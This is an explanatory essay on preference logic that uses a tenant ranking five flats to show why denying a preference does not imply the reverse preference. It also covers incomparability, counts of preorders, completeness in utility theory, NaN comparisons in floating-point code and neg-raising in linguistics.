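# Preference, indifference and incomparability: why denying a preference does not reverse it

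## The four ways two options can compare

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which a person, or a group acting as one, rates one option against another. Economics, decision theory and moral philosophy all rely on the notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference from a judgement such as "this is good", which concerns one thing by itself, and from an impersonal "X is better than Y", because a preference always belongs to someone. The study of the formal properties of preferences goes back to Aristotle's *Topics*. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 proposed the first complete systems of what philosophers now call preference logic.

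If someone does not prefer X to Y, it does not follow that she prefers Y to X, though in ordinary talk it is easy to infer the second from the first. She may prefer Y, but she may also find the two equally good or have no ranking of them.

### Two questions about each pair

Take a tenant who is choosing among five flats. She gives each flat a score for quiet and a score for closeness to work, higher being better, and writes the two scores in that order:

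| Flat | Quiet | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

She counts one flat as at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high on both criteria. This dominance rule includes no rate of exchange between quiet and closeness, so it does not rank two flats when one is quieter and the other is closer.

Let X and Y stand for any two options, and write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y in the agent's view". Logicians call this relation weak preference. Formally, it is a set of ordered pairs. *Counting Transitive Relations* (Pfeiffer, 2004) defines a relation on a set as any selection of ordered pairs of the set's members. The order within a pair matters. The pair (A+, A) belongs to the tenant's set because A+ scores higher than A for quiet (9 against 8) and the same for closeness (3 each), but (A, A+) does not.

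Five flats make 25 ordered pairs, and 13 of them are in her set. Five of the 13 pair each flat with itself. Two more are (A, C) and (C, A), since A and C have the same scores. Another two are (A+, A) and (A+, C), and the last four put each of the other flats above D.

For any two options X and Y, we can ask whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X. Each answer is yes or no, so there are four possible combinations.

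| Is X ≽ Y? | Is Y ≽ X? | Name of the case | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y | X = A+, Y = A |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X | X = D, Y = B |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y | X = A, Y = C |
| no | no | incomparability | X ∥ Y | X = A, Y = B |

All four cases occur among the five flats, which make ten unordered pairs. The tenant strictly prefers one flat to the other in six pairs and is indifferent in one, between A and C. B is incomparable with A, A+ and C, which accounts for the remaining three pairs.

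Several facts about preference follow from the table. Nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, because that would require both a yes and a no to the same question. Someone who is indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between Y and X, and strictly prefers neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these facts as part of what the words mean, along with the fact that every option is exactly as good as itself. It also describes another approach, in which Halldén took "better" and "equal in value" as the basic ideas, from which "at least as good" can be defined as "better or equal in value". Under either approach, the answer to both questions can be no, as in the bottom row of the table.

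Starting from strict preference alone is riskier. The tenant's strict preferences form a set of six ordered pairs, which doesn't include (A, C), (C, A), (A, B) or (B, A). A record of strict preferences therefore doesn't distinguish two flats that she rates exactly equal from two that she cannot rank. Mathematicians often call any unranked pair under a strict order "incomparable", including ties. For preferences, it is more useful to call a pair incomparable only when the answer to both questions is no.

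### Four properties and the orders they define

Mathematicians sort relations like ≽ by which of a few properties they have. Four matter for preferences.

- Reflexivity: X ≽ X for every option X. The tenant's relation has this property, since every score is at least as high as itself.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Her relation has this property too, and gets it from the numbers: if one flat matches or beats a second on both scores, and the second matches or beats a third, so does the first.
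- Completeness: for every X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. Her relation fails here, because of A and B.
- Antisymmetry: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, then X and Y are the same option. Her relation fails here as well. A and C are two different flats, with two different front doors, and she rates them equal.

Completeness rules out the bottom row of the table, and antisymmetry rules out the indifference row except when an option is compared with itself. Completeness also implies reflexivity, since X and Y can be the same option.

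If weak preference is transitive, then so are strict preference and indifference, and combining a strict preference with an indifference gives a strict preference. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z. Then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, so X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, then Y ≽ Z and Z ≽ X would give Y ≽ X, which contradicts X ≻ Y. Hence X ≻ Z. The tenant who prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and C must therefore prefer A+ to C, which matches the scores.

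Philosophers have argued over transitivity more than over any other property of preference. One well-known objection uses 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she may call every such pair equally good. By transitivity, the first and last cups would then be equally good, but she prefers the first. A common reply is that the problem comes from humans' limited ability to tell things apart, a limit an ideally rational agent would not have. The flats avoid the problem because the tenant compares written scores and can always tell 8 from 9.

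A relation that is reflexive and transitive is a preorder (some authors write quasi-order). Adding antisymmetry, completeness or both gives three narrower types.

| Type of order | Properties | Ties between distinct options? | Incomparable pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | possible | possible |
| Partial order | the same, and antisymmetric | none | possible |
| Total preorder | the same as a preorder, and complete | possible | none |
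| Linear order | all four | none | none |

"Possible" means allowed but not required, so a linear order, such as the finishing order of a race without ties, also satisfies the definitions of the other three types.

The tenant's relation is a preorder and belongs to none of the narrower types. In a diagram of the relation, D is at the bottom because every other flat is strictly better. Above D, the diagram forks into two branches. On one, A and C share a place because they tie, and A+ is above them. B is alone on the other. No line joins B to the first branch, so drawing B level with A, level with A+ or somewhere in between would represent the same order.

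The drawing illustrates a general method that Pfeiffer sets out. If we group all options that tie with one another and treat each group as a single item, the groups form a partial order. The flats make four groups: A with C, and A+, B and D each alone. Conversely, any way of sorting options into groups, together with any partial order on the groups, yields a preorder. Ties therefore occur only within groups, and missing comparisons only between them.

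Which pairs are incomparable depends on the tenant's rule as much as on the scores. Suppose she counted one flat as at least as good as another only when it scored higher on both criteria or had identical scores. A+ would then lose its advantage over A, because the two are equally close to work, and the set would shrink from 13 ordered pairs to 11. Suppose instead that she compared flats by quiet first and used closeness only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, first letter first. The set would grow to 16 pairs, and every flat would be comparable with every other. A+ would rank first, followed by A and C tied, then B, then D. With the same scores, only the lexicographic rule ranks A against B.

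### How much completeness assumes

We can measure the strength of completeness by counting the orders it excludes. The condition sounds mild because it seems to require only making up one's mind.

Three options form three pairs, and each pair can fall into any of the four cases in the table, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 reflexive relations. Transitivity rules out 35 of them, such as the one with X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and X ∥ Z, and leaves 29 preorders. The options are labelled, so "X above Y" and "Y above X" count as different orders.

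The 29 preorders on three options can be listed by hand. Nineteen are partial orders, where nothing ties. All three options may be incomparable (1 way), one pair may be ranked with the third option incomparable with both (6 ways), or all three may form a single ranking (6 ways). One option may also lie above two that are incomparable with each other (3 ways) or below two such options (3 ways). Thirteen are total preorders, where nothing is incomparable. They consist of one three-way tie, 6 orders in which two options tie and the third lies above or below them, and 6 rankings without ties. The 6 rankings without ties are in both groups. Another 3 preorders, in which two options tie and the third is incomparable with both, are in neither group. The total is 19 + 13 − 6 + 3 = 29.

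For larger numbers the recipe of groups and partial orders becomes a formula. Let S(n, k) be the number of ways to split n options into k non-empty groups, and P(k) the number of partial orders on k items. Pfeiffer shows that the number of preorders on n options is

Q(n) = S(n, 1) P(1) + S(n, 2) P(2) + … + S(n, n) P(n).

For four options this gives 1 × 1 + 7 × 3 + 6 × 19 + 1 × 219 = 355. Total preorders are counted the same way, but with k factorial, the number of linear orders on k groups, in place of P(k). This gives 1 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 6 + 1 × 24 = 75. There is no such shortcut for P(k), because counting partial orders seems to require building an example of every distinct shape.

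| Type of order | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorders | 29 | 355 | 6,942 |
| Partial orders | 19 | 219 | 4,231 |
| Total preorders | 13 | 75 | 541 |
| Linear orders | 6 | 24 | 120 |

The top two rows match two sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *A000798* for preorders and *A001035* for partial orders. The other two rows follow from the formulas above.

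Of the 29 preorders on three options, 13 are complete, or 45 per cent. The share is 21 per cent on four options and about 8 per cent on five, and it keeps falling towards zero because the total number of preorders grows far faster than the number of complete ones. A complete preorder assigns each of n options to one of at most n levels, so there are at most n to the power n of them, while the total number of preorders grows roughly as 2 to the power n²/4.

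These figures show how many patterns the assumption forbids. They give every pattern the same weight, so they don't measure how often real people's preferences fall into a forbidden one, which is an empirical question.

### Why economists assume completeness, and who doubted it

Economists have assumed completeness mostly because it is useful. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should only make comparisons of better and worse. If those comparisons cover every pair of options, an economist can usually represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a single number. Of any two numbers, one is always at least as large as the other. A complete ranking also guarantees that every finite list of options contains one at least as good as all the rest, so the theory can predict a choice.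 Bayesian decision theory assumes agents with such rankings, as does social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Nurmi calls complete and transitive individual preferences the starting point of modern social choice theory, but argues that completeness may quite plausibly fail.

Everyday choices often require much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best. She does not need to rank the other four, so her choice requires only four of the ten pairwise comparisons, those between her favorite and each of the others. This shows that an agent can often manage without complete preferences. It does not show that she lacks them, since she might be able to rank the other four if asked.

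John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, showed in 1944 how to derive numerical utilities from choices between gambles. They assumed an individual whose preferences cover every pair of events, and they acknowledged that their method of measurement depends on this assumption. They allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases in which a person can say neither which of two alternatives she prefers nor that they are equally desirable. They considered how often such cases occur to be a factual question that deserved further study, and they correctly identified the mathematical question as whether preference orders events completely or only partially.

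They also used this point to criticize the economics of their day, which relied on indifference curves, lines that join all the bundles of goods a person finds equally good. They argued that the curves do not exist if some bundles are incomparable, and that if all bundles and gambles over them are comparable, economists can derive numerical utilities and no longer need the curves.

One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's examples uses this assumption. A person can choose one unit of some good for certain, or a gamble that yields two units with probability *a* and otherwise nothing. They wanted to find the ratio of the utility of one unit to the utility of two. The ratio is higher than *a* if she prefers the certain unit and lower if she prefers the gamble. If she cannot state a preference either way, they set the ratio equal to *a*. This last step is sound for an agent with complete preferences,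 because she must be indifferent if she prefers neither option. But an agent with incomplete preferences might state no preference because she cannot compare the two options. The same step would then treat her as indifferent and assign her a precise ratio that her preferences do not support.

Eighteen years later, the Israeli-American mathematician Robert Aumann developed a theory parallel to theirs that does not assume completeness, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. The other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but they can be defended as standards that a rational person would want to meet. Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard. His objection is stronger than the earlier doubt, which concerned only how people actually are. On his view, a tenant who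 leaves A and B unranked need not be making a mistake.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) object to complete preferences in social choice theory, partly on the ground that individuals are sometimes intrinsically indecisive. They cite a line of work on such individuals that begins with Aumann's paper.

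## Denying a preference and reversing it

"She does not prefer A to B" is the negation of "she prefers A to B". "She prefers B to A" is its converse, the same relation with the terms swapped. Whether the negation implies the converse depends on which preference relation the speaker denies and on what kind of order the person's preferences form.

### What each denial leaves open

The four cases of the previous section come from two yes-or-no questions, whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X. Denying that she weakly prefers X to Y, written ¬(X ≽ Y), means answering no to the first question and leaving the second open. If Y ≽ X holds, she strictly prefers Y, and if it fails, X and Y are incomparable. She cannot be indifferent, because indifference requires a yes to both questions.

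Denying a strict preference, ¬(X ≻ Y), is a weaker claim than reversing it, Y ≻ X. Strictly preferring X means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and the denial rules out only that combination. The person may prefer Y, be indifferent, or have no ranking of the two.

| Denial | Y ≻ X | X ∼ Y | X ∥ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(X ≽ Y) | possible: X = A, Y = A+ | excluded | possible: X = A, Y = B |
| ¬(X ≻ Y) | possible: X = A, Y = A+ | possible: X = A, Y = C | possible: X = A, Y = B |

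The same denial can be true for different reasons. A is not at least as good as A+ because A+ is strictly better. A is also not at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A either, because B is closer to work and A is quieter.

Weak preference fails for 12 of the tenant's 25 ordered pairs. In 6 of these she strictly prefers the second flat, and the other 6 are her three incomparable pairs, each counted in both orders. Strict preference fails for 14 of the 20 ordered pairs of different flats: 6 with the opposite strict preference, 2 with a tie and 6 with no ranking. Someone who took every denial to mean the opposite strict preference would be right in 6 of 12 cases for weak preference and 6 of 14 for strict.

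The errors can also make a consistent tenant look inconsistent. Suppose an interviewer already knows that she prefers A+ to A. He asks whether A+ is at least as good as B, she says no, and he writes down B ≻ A+. He then asks whether B is at least as good as A, she says no again, and he writes down A ≻ B. His notes contain the cycle B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ B, although her answers were truthful and her preference relation is transitive.

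### When the reversal is valid

The implication from ¬(X ≽ Y) to Y ≻ X holds for all pairs exactly when the relation is complete. To prove that completeness is sufficient, suppose the relation is complete and X ≽ Y fails. Completeness requires at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, so Y ≽ X holds. By definition, Y ≽ X and ¬(X ≽ Y) together mean Y ≻ X.

For the other direction, suppose that ¬(X ≽ Y) always implies Y ≻ X, and take any X and Y. If X ≽ Y holds, the pair is comparable. If it fails, then Y ≻ X, which implies Y ≽ X, so the pair is again comparable. Every option is also comparable with itself, because if X ≽ X failed, the rule would give X ≻ X, which is impossible. Neither direction uses transitivity.

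For distinct X and Y, ¬(X ≻ Y) always implies Y ≻ X exactly when every two distinct options are comparable and no two of them tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comparability between distinct options weak connectivity, and it becomes completeness once we add that every option is as good as itself. If all distinct options are comparable and none tie, exactly one of X ≻ Y and Y ≻ X holds, so denying one implies the other. If X and Y tie or are incomparable, neither strict preference holds, so ¬(X ≻ Y) is true but Y ≻ X is false. The rule is restricted to distinct options because X ≻ X is false in every order, so its denial is true, but reversing it gives X ≻ X again, which is still false.

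A preorder that meets both conditions is a linear order. Of the 29 preorders on three options, 13 let us reverse every denied weak preference, and only 6 let us reverse every denied strict preference between distinct options.

The lexicographic version of the tenant's rule ranks every flat but leaves A and C tied above B. B ≽ A is false, so A ≻ B follows, as it must in a complete order. A ≻ C is also false, but C ≻ A does not follow, because A and C tie. In any total preorder, denying A ≻ C implies only the weak statement C ≽ A. If the tenant then broke the tie by rent, and A were cheaper, her order would be linear and she could reverse every denial about two different flats.

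To reverse the denial of a weak preference between two flats, we only need to know that the tenant can compare them, not that her whole preference relation is complete. To reverse the denial of a strict preference, we also need to know that she is not indifferent between them. We cannot learn either fact from the denial itself.

### Negating the things compared

A third operation keeps the word "prefers" and negates what stands on either side of it. It applies to states of affairs, which a sentence can express and which can therefore be true or false. It doesn't apply directly to flats, since "not-B" is not a flat. Let p be "the tenant has a balcony" and q be "the tenant has a parking space". These can be true together, unlike two flats of which she can rent only one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preferences between such states combinative. We can form three other statements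 from p ≻ q.

| Operation | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| negation | ¬(p ≻ q) | She does not prefer a balcony to a parking space. |
| converse | q ≻ p | She prefers a parking space to a balcony. |
| contraposition | ¬q ≻ ¬p | She prefers having no parking space to having no balcony. |

The negation and the converse of p ≻ q both conflict with it, but its contrapositive, ¬q ≻ ¬p, seems to follow from it. If she cares more about the balcony, she would presumably rather go without the parking space than without the balcony. Halldén accepted this inference in 1957 in two systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents together.

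Contraposition is a theorem of Halldén's Theory A. One of the theory's postulates, called expansion, is that p ≻ q holds if and only if (p and ¬q) ≻ (q and ¬p). Under this principle, comparing a balcony with a parking space means comparing having only the balcony with having only the parking space. Applying expansion to ¬q ≻ ¬p gives (¬q and p) ≻ (¬p and q), which is the same comparison in a different order. If we may substitute logically equivalent sentences for each other, as most preference logics assume, then p ≻ q and ¬q ≻ ¬p are equivalent. The derivation does not require completeness, which is only one of fourteen optional additions to Theory A.

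Theory B does not allow "and" or "or" inside a preference statement, so it cannot state expansion. Halldén therefore made contraposition a postulate of Theory B, along with completeness. (The two theories also use different senses of "equal in value".) One of his worked examples uses contraposition to show that someone who is indifferent between p and not-p, and between q and not-q, cannot prefer p to q. If she did, contraposition would give ¬q ≻ ¬p. Because she is indifferent between each state and its negation, we can replace ¬q with q and ¬p with p. This gives q ≻ p, which contradicts p ≻ q.

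Von Wright adopted expansion in 1963 and interpreted it in terms of change. The tenant might start from any of four situations. If she has both a balcony and a parking space, preferring the balcony means that she would rather lose the parking space than the balcony. If she has neither, she would rather gain only the balcony than only the parking space. If she has only the balcony, she would rather keep it than exchange it for the parking space, and if she has only the parking space, she would rather exchange it for the balcony than keep it. In all four, the choice is between ending up with only the balcony and ending up with only the parking space. On this reading, contraposition hardly adds anything, because "no parking space rather than no balcony" describes the same choice.

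Von Wright also required everything else to stay the same, and required the preference to hold whatever that "everything else" is. This principle is called amplification. Suppose the tenant would prefer the parking space if she owned a car and the balcony if she did not. Then she does not prefer the balcony to the parking space in von Wright's sense, because that preference fails if she has a car. She does not prefer the parking space to the balcony either, because that preference fails if she has no car. Both denials are true, even though she may be able to rank any two fully described situations easily.

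The American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected both expansion and contraposition in 1966. Cvetković (1994), in *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems*, quotes their argument, in which a state's intrinsic value depends on the pleasure or displeasure it entails. There being happy Americans is better than there being stones, because only the first state entails any pleasure. By contraposition, there being no stones would have to be better than there being no happy Americans. But neither of these negative states entails any pleasure or displeasure, so Chisholm and Sosa concluded that neither is better.

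Their case against expansion has the same source. Let p be that there are not three happy Greeks, and let q be that there are two unhappy Romans. Then p is better than q, since q entails displeasure and p does not. Expansion would require "p and not-q", a state with neither the happy Greeks nor the unhappy Romans, to be better than "q and not-p", a state with both. But Chisholm and Sosa judged the state with both to be better.

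Von Wright replied in 1972 that such criticism had not convinced him. The two sides seem to me to be measuring different things, and a small calculation shows the difference.

If the existence of happy Americans has a value of 1 and the other three states (no happy Americans, stones, no stones) have a value of 0, then happy Americans rank above stones, but the two negative states tie, as Chisholm and Sosa held. Nicholas Rescher, who gave preference logic its first formal semantics in the 1960s, proposed several measures, including the value of a state minus the value of its negation. On this measure, happy Americans score 1, no happy Americans −1, and stones and no stones both 0. Happy Americans still rank above stones, but no stones now ranks above no happy Americans.

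Contraposition holds whenever negating a state changes the sign of its score, since changing the signs of two numbers reverses their order. Dirk van Dalen, who generalised Rescher's semantics in 1974, made this an explicit condition, and contraposition is an axiom only of his system that meets it. Cvetković observes that none of the interpretations Rescher examined supports Chisholm and Sosa, but van Dalen's weaker systems, which lack this axiom, allow their view. The objection therefore succeeds if "better" compares what each state is worth by itself, but fails if it compares the difference each state makes or, as in von Wright, the situations in which one state holds without the other.

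Even where contraposition is valid, it does not turn the denial of a preference into the reverse preference. If p ≻ q and ¬q ≻ ¬p are equivalent, denying one only amounts to denying the other. Negating both terms while keeping their order does reverse a preference in one special case that matters for ordinary speech. If the tenant must rent exactly one of A and B, not renting A is the same as renting B, and not renting B is the same as renting A. Preferring not renting A to not renting B is therefore the same as preferring B to A.

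### "Not less than" in computing

The same four cases occur in floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part. Under the IEEE 754 standard, which most modern processors follow, the first of two values can be less than the second, equal to it, greater than it, or unordered relative to it. The standard includes a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison that involves NaN is unordered, so "x is less than y" and "x is at least y" are both false if either value is NaN.

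Suppose a letting website calculates a flat's average rating by dividing the sum of its ratings by their number. A flat without ratings gets zero divided by zero, which is NaN. The site hides every flat whose average is below 5. A programmer tidying the code replaces this rule with one that shows every flat whose average is at least 5. The two versions do the same thing for ordinary numbers.

| Average rating | Is it below 5? | Is it at least 5? | Original code | Rewritten code |
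|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | yes | shows the flat | shows the flat |
| 3 | yes | no | hides the flat | hides the flat |
| NaN | no | no | shows the flat | hides the flat |

The rewritten code hides every unrated flat. The site's owners should decide whether to show unrated flats, but here the programmer has changed whether they appear without noticing that this was a decision.

A search for the highest number can go wrong more badly. A typical program goes through a list, stores the highest value so far, and replaces it whenever a new value is greater. Suppose a programmer changes the condition to "whenever the new value is not less than or equal to the stored value", and the list is 7, NaN, 2. NaN is not less than or equal to 7, so it replaces 7. Then 2 is not less than or equal to NaN, so it replaces NaN, and the program returns 2 as the highest value. The same faulty condition, applied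 to the tenant's flats in the order A+, B, C, replaces A+ with B and then B with C, which she likes strictly less than A+.

The programming language Rust builds the distinction into its types. If a type has the property `PartialOrd`, comparing two of its values returns less, equal, greater or nothing, while the property `Ord` guarantees one of the first three answers. Floating-point numbers have only `PartialOrd`. Rust's ordinary sorting function requires `Ord`, so the compiler rejects its use on a list of floating-point numbers. The programmer has to choose another method and decide how to handle NaN. Clippy, a tool that checks Rust code for common mistakes, warns about negated comparisons on types that are only partially ordered.

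NaN differs from an unranked flat in that it is not equal to itself, so "less than or equal to" on floating-point numbers is not reflexive and therefore not a preorder. The tenant may be unable to rank B against A, but she still rates B exactly as good as itself.

### Why speech invites the slip

Someone with no feelings about a party could truthfully say "I don't want to go", since the sentence literally means only that they lack a wish to go. Listeners usually take it to mean "I want not to go". Linguists call it neg-raising when people interpret a negation on the main verb as if it belonged to the subordinate clause. "Think", "believe" and "expect" behave the same way, but "say" and "claim" do not. For example, "John doesn't claim that Bill left" does not suggest that John claims Bill stayed.

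If wanting to go is, roughly, preferring going to not going, then "I don't want to go" denies that preference, while "I want not to go" expresses the reverse preference, for not going over going, because those are the only two options.

The main semantic explanation, which dates back to Renate Bartsch in 1973, is that the listener assumes the speaker either wants to go or wants not to go. The sentence rules out that he wants to go, so the listener concludes that he wants not to. Linguists call the listener's assumption an excluded-middle inference. It excludes both indifference and incomparability, the two cases that have to be absent before anyone can reverse a denied strict preference.

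If the stronger meaning depends on an assumption, it should disappear when the assumption is implausible, and it does. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (An and White, 2019) gives the example of Bill, who doesn't know who killed Caesar and isn't even sure that Brutus and Caesar lived at the same time. When we hear that Bill doesn't believe Brutus killed Caesar, we don't conclude that he believes Brutus didn't do it. Subject and tense matter too. "I don't know that Jo left" can suggest that the speaker thinks Jo stayed, but "I didn't know that Jo left" does not. This fits the account, because what listeners assume about someone's opinions plausibly depends on who that person is and when they held those opinions.

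The rival explanation is syntactic. Charles Fillmore proposed in 1963 that the negation starts in the lower clause and moves up, so that the sentence contains "want not to go" at some level of its structure. Supporters point to phrases such as "in years", which normally need a negation in their own clause. "James doesn't think that Marie has been here in years" is good English, but "James isn't certain that Marie has been here in years" is not. Later semantic theories explain this contrast without moving the negation, so it no longer decides between the two explanations. Mirrazi and Zeijlstra (2021) grant that semantic and pragmatic accounts are generally better equipped than syntactic ones.

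The verb "like" gives the semantic account further support. Romoli and Mandelkern, in *What's not to like*, note that listeners usually understand "Fred doesn't like that Marie was hired" to mean that he dislikes it. The literal meaning is weaker, because a speaker can add that Fred doesn't dislike it either and is completely indifferent. A speaker can't do this with "even" and "odd", because a whole number that is not even has to be odd. Still, the stronger reading is real, because "Either Fred doesn't like that Marie was hired or he doesn't care" sounds fine. If "doesn't like" also covered not caring here, the sentence would sound as strange as "either John is in France or he is in Paris". Moving the negation into the lower clause cannot produce the stronger reading, because it would give "Fred likes that Marie was not hired", which implies that she wasn't.

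Examples like these rest on the judgement of a few linguists, but An and White measured the inference with 1,108 participants recruited online. They tested 925 verbs in up to six sentence patterns, in the past and present tense, with "I" or a third person as the subject. For each sentence, participants used a slider to rate how likely the speaker was to mean the version with the negation in the lower clause. "Want" and "expect" followed by an infinitive showed strong neg-raising, as did "think" and "believe" followed by a "that" clause. "Try", "manage", "know" and "say" did not. In the statistical model that best fitted the ratings, some of the inferences came from particular verbs and others from the structure of the clause.

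These results do not show that people hear "she doesn't prefer A to B" as "she prefers B to A". An and White do not list "prefer" among their standard examples, and "prefer A to B" fits none of their six patterns. All six have a lower clause that the negation can belong to, while "prefer A to B" has only two nouns. The nearest parallel is probably "John doesn't like apples", which people hear as "John dislikes apples". Romoli and Mandelkern think this may have the same explanation as neg-raising. It would be no surprise if "prefer" worked this way too, since a listener need only assume that the tenant has a favourite. Establishing this would require asking listeners what they take "she doesn't prefer A to B" to mean, with the possible answers including that she ranks A and B equally and that she does not rank them at all.

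## How to tell indifference from incomparability

Suppose the tenant truthfully says that she prefers neither A to B nor B to A. She may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. An interviewer could ask whether each flat is at least as good as the other, but if she takes "at least as good" to mean "not worse", she will answer yes both times in either case. Her preferences about other flats are often more informative.

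### Halldén's two senses of "equally good"

In 1957 Halldén distinguished two senses of "equally good", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In the negative sense, p and q are equally good if neither is better than the other. In the positive sense, they are equally good if they compare in the same way with every option r:

- r is better than p if and only if r is better than q, and
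- p is better than r if and only if q is better than r.

Two options that are equally good in the positive sense are also equally good in the negative sense, but the reverse may not hold. If p and q meet both conditions for every r, they meet them when r is q. Since q is not better than itself, neither option is better than the other.

The distinction explains why Halldén made completeness a postulate of his Theory B but only an optional addition to Theory A. Theory B uses the negative sense, in which two states are equally good if neither is better. Completeness is then true by definition, since either one of the two is better or neither is. In Theory A, which uses the positive sense, completeness is the substantial claim that two states compare in the same way with everything else whenever neither is better than the other.

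A and C are equally good in both senses, but A and B only in the negative one.

| Other flat | Compared with A | Compared with C | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ preferred | A+ preferred | neither preferred |
| D | D less preferred | D less preferred | D less preferred |

The tenant also has no preference between A and B or between C and B, so A and C compare in the same way with all the other flats. A and B differ only in how they compare with A+, which she prefers to A but not to B. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B as well.

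The result depends on A+ being on the list. If the list contained only A, B, C and D, her only strict preferences would be for A, B and C over D, so A and B would pass the positive test, as A and C do. A person with transitive preferences is not indifferent between two options that fail the test, but two options may pass only because the list is too short. An investigator who suspects incomparability should therefore add an option slightly better than one of the two.

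### When "neither preferred" means a tie

Anyone who records only strict preferences and treats all other pairs as ties is using Halldén's negative sense. This is safe if strict preference is negatively transitive:

if ¬(X ≻ Y) and ¬(Y ≻ Z), then ¬(X ≻ Z).

An equivalent version is easier to apply. If she prefers X to Z (X ≻ Z), then for any third option Y, she must prefer X to Y (X ≻ Y) or Y to Z (Y ≻ Z).

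Negative transitivity makes the two senses of "equally good" coincide. Suppose she prefers neither X nor Y to the other, and X ≻ Z. By negative transitivity, X ≻ Y or Y ≻ Z. She does not prefer X to Y, so she must prefer Y to Z. If instead Z ≻ X, then Z ≻ Y or Y ≻ X. She does not prefer Y to X, so she must prefer Z to Y. The same reasoning works with X and Y exchanged, so X and Y compare the same way with every Z.

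If strict preference is transitive, no condition weaker than negative transitivity would be enough. When negative transitivity fails, there are options with X ≻ Z but neither X ≻ Y nor Y ≻ Z. She cannot prefer Y to X, because Y ≻ X and X ≻ Z would give Y ≻ Z. She cannot prefer Z to Y either, because X ≻ Z and Z ≻ Y would give X ≻ Y. So Y is unranked against both X and Z. X and Y are then equally good in the negative sense but not in the positive one, because she prefers X to Z but does not prefer Y to Z.

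In every failure, therefore, she strictly prefers one option to another and ranks a third against neither. A+, A and B form this pattern, as do A+, C and B. On three options, the pattern occurs in 6 of the 19 partial orders. In the other 13, we can treat every unranked pair as a tie, which gives the 13 total preorders.

### The small-improvement argument

We know A and B are incomparable for the tenant because we know her rule. Most people do not rank careers or homes by a stated rule, so philosophers have tried to establish incomparability from judgements about particular cases.

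According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at such an argument about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa gave another in 1974. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, quotes de Sousa's example of a woman who seems indifferent between $1,000 and her virtue. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she really were indifferent, she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She doesn't, so de Sousa concluded that the money and her virtue are incomparable.

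Joseph Raz made the argument in 1986 about a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang, who named it the small-improvement argument in 2002, compared a career in corporate law with one in philosophy and improved the legal career by $1,000. Raz and Chang wrote about which option is better, while de Sousa wrote about what someone prefers, but the steps are the same. Applied to the flats, they are:

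| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬(A ≻ B) and ¬(B ≻ A) | judgement about the case |
| 2 | A+ ≻ A | judgement about the case |
| 3 | ¬(A+ ≻ B) | judgement about the case |
| 4 | If A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, then A+ ≻ B | transitivity |
| 5 | ¬(A ∼ B) | steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∥ B | steps 1 and 5 |

The improvement has to be clear enough that she prefers A+ to A, and small enough that it does not also make her prefer A+ to B. An extra point for quiet meets both requirements for the tenant. In ordinary cases, a very large improvement might not be small enough, since someone who cannot rank law against music might still choose law if the salary were a hundred times higher.

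In 2016, Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter presented a version of the argument that they claimed does not need transitivity. They supposed that A and B are equal and replaced B with A in "A+ is not preferred to B". This gives "A+ is not preferred to A", which contradicts step 2. Raleigh replies that the replacement is legitimate only if "equal" means that A and B are the same thing. Two flats that a tenant likes equally are still two flats, and we need a further principle to conclude that she must compare both with A+ in the same way. Chang explicitly states such a principle, which she calls the substitutability of equality, and it entails step 4. Her principle also amounts to reading "equally good" in Halldén's positive sense.

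Philosophers can accept the conclusion but disagree about what explains it. Some attribute such cases to vagueness, while Chang holds that the options stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls parity.

### Keeping completeness and dropping transitivity

Raleigh's main objection is that the same three judgements about the case can be used to argue against transitivity if we assume completeness instead. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, so by completeness she is indifferent between them. She prefers A+ to A but not to B, so Step 4 is false and transitivity fails. The three judgements are inconsistent with completeness and transitivity together, but they are not enough to decide which of the two to reject.

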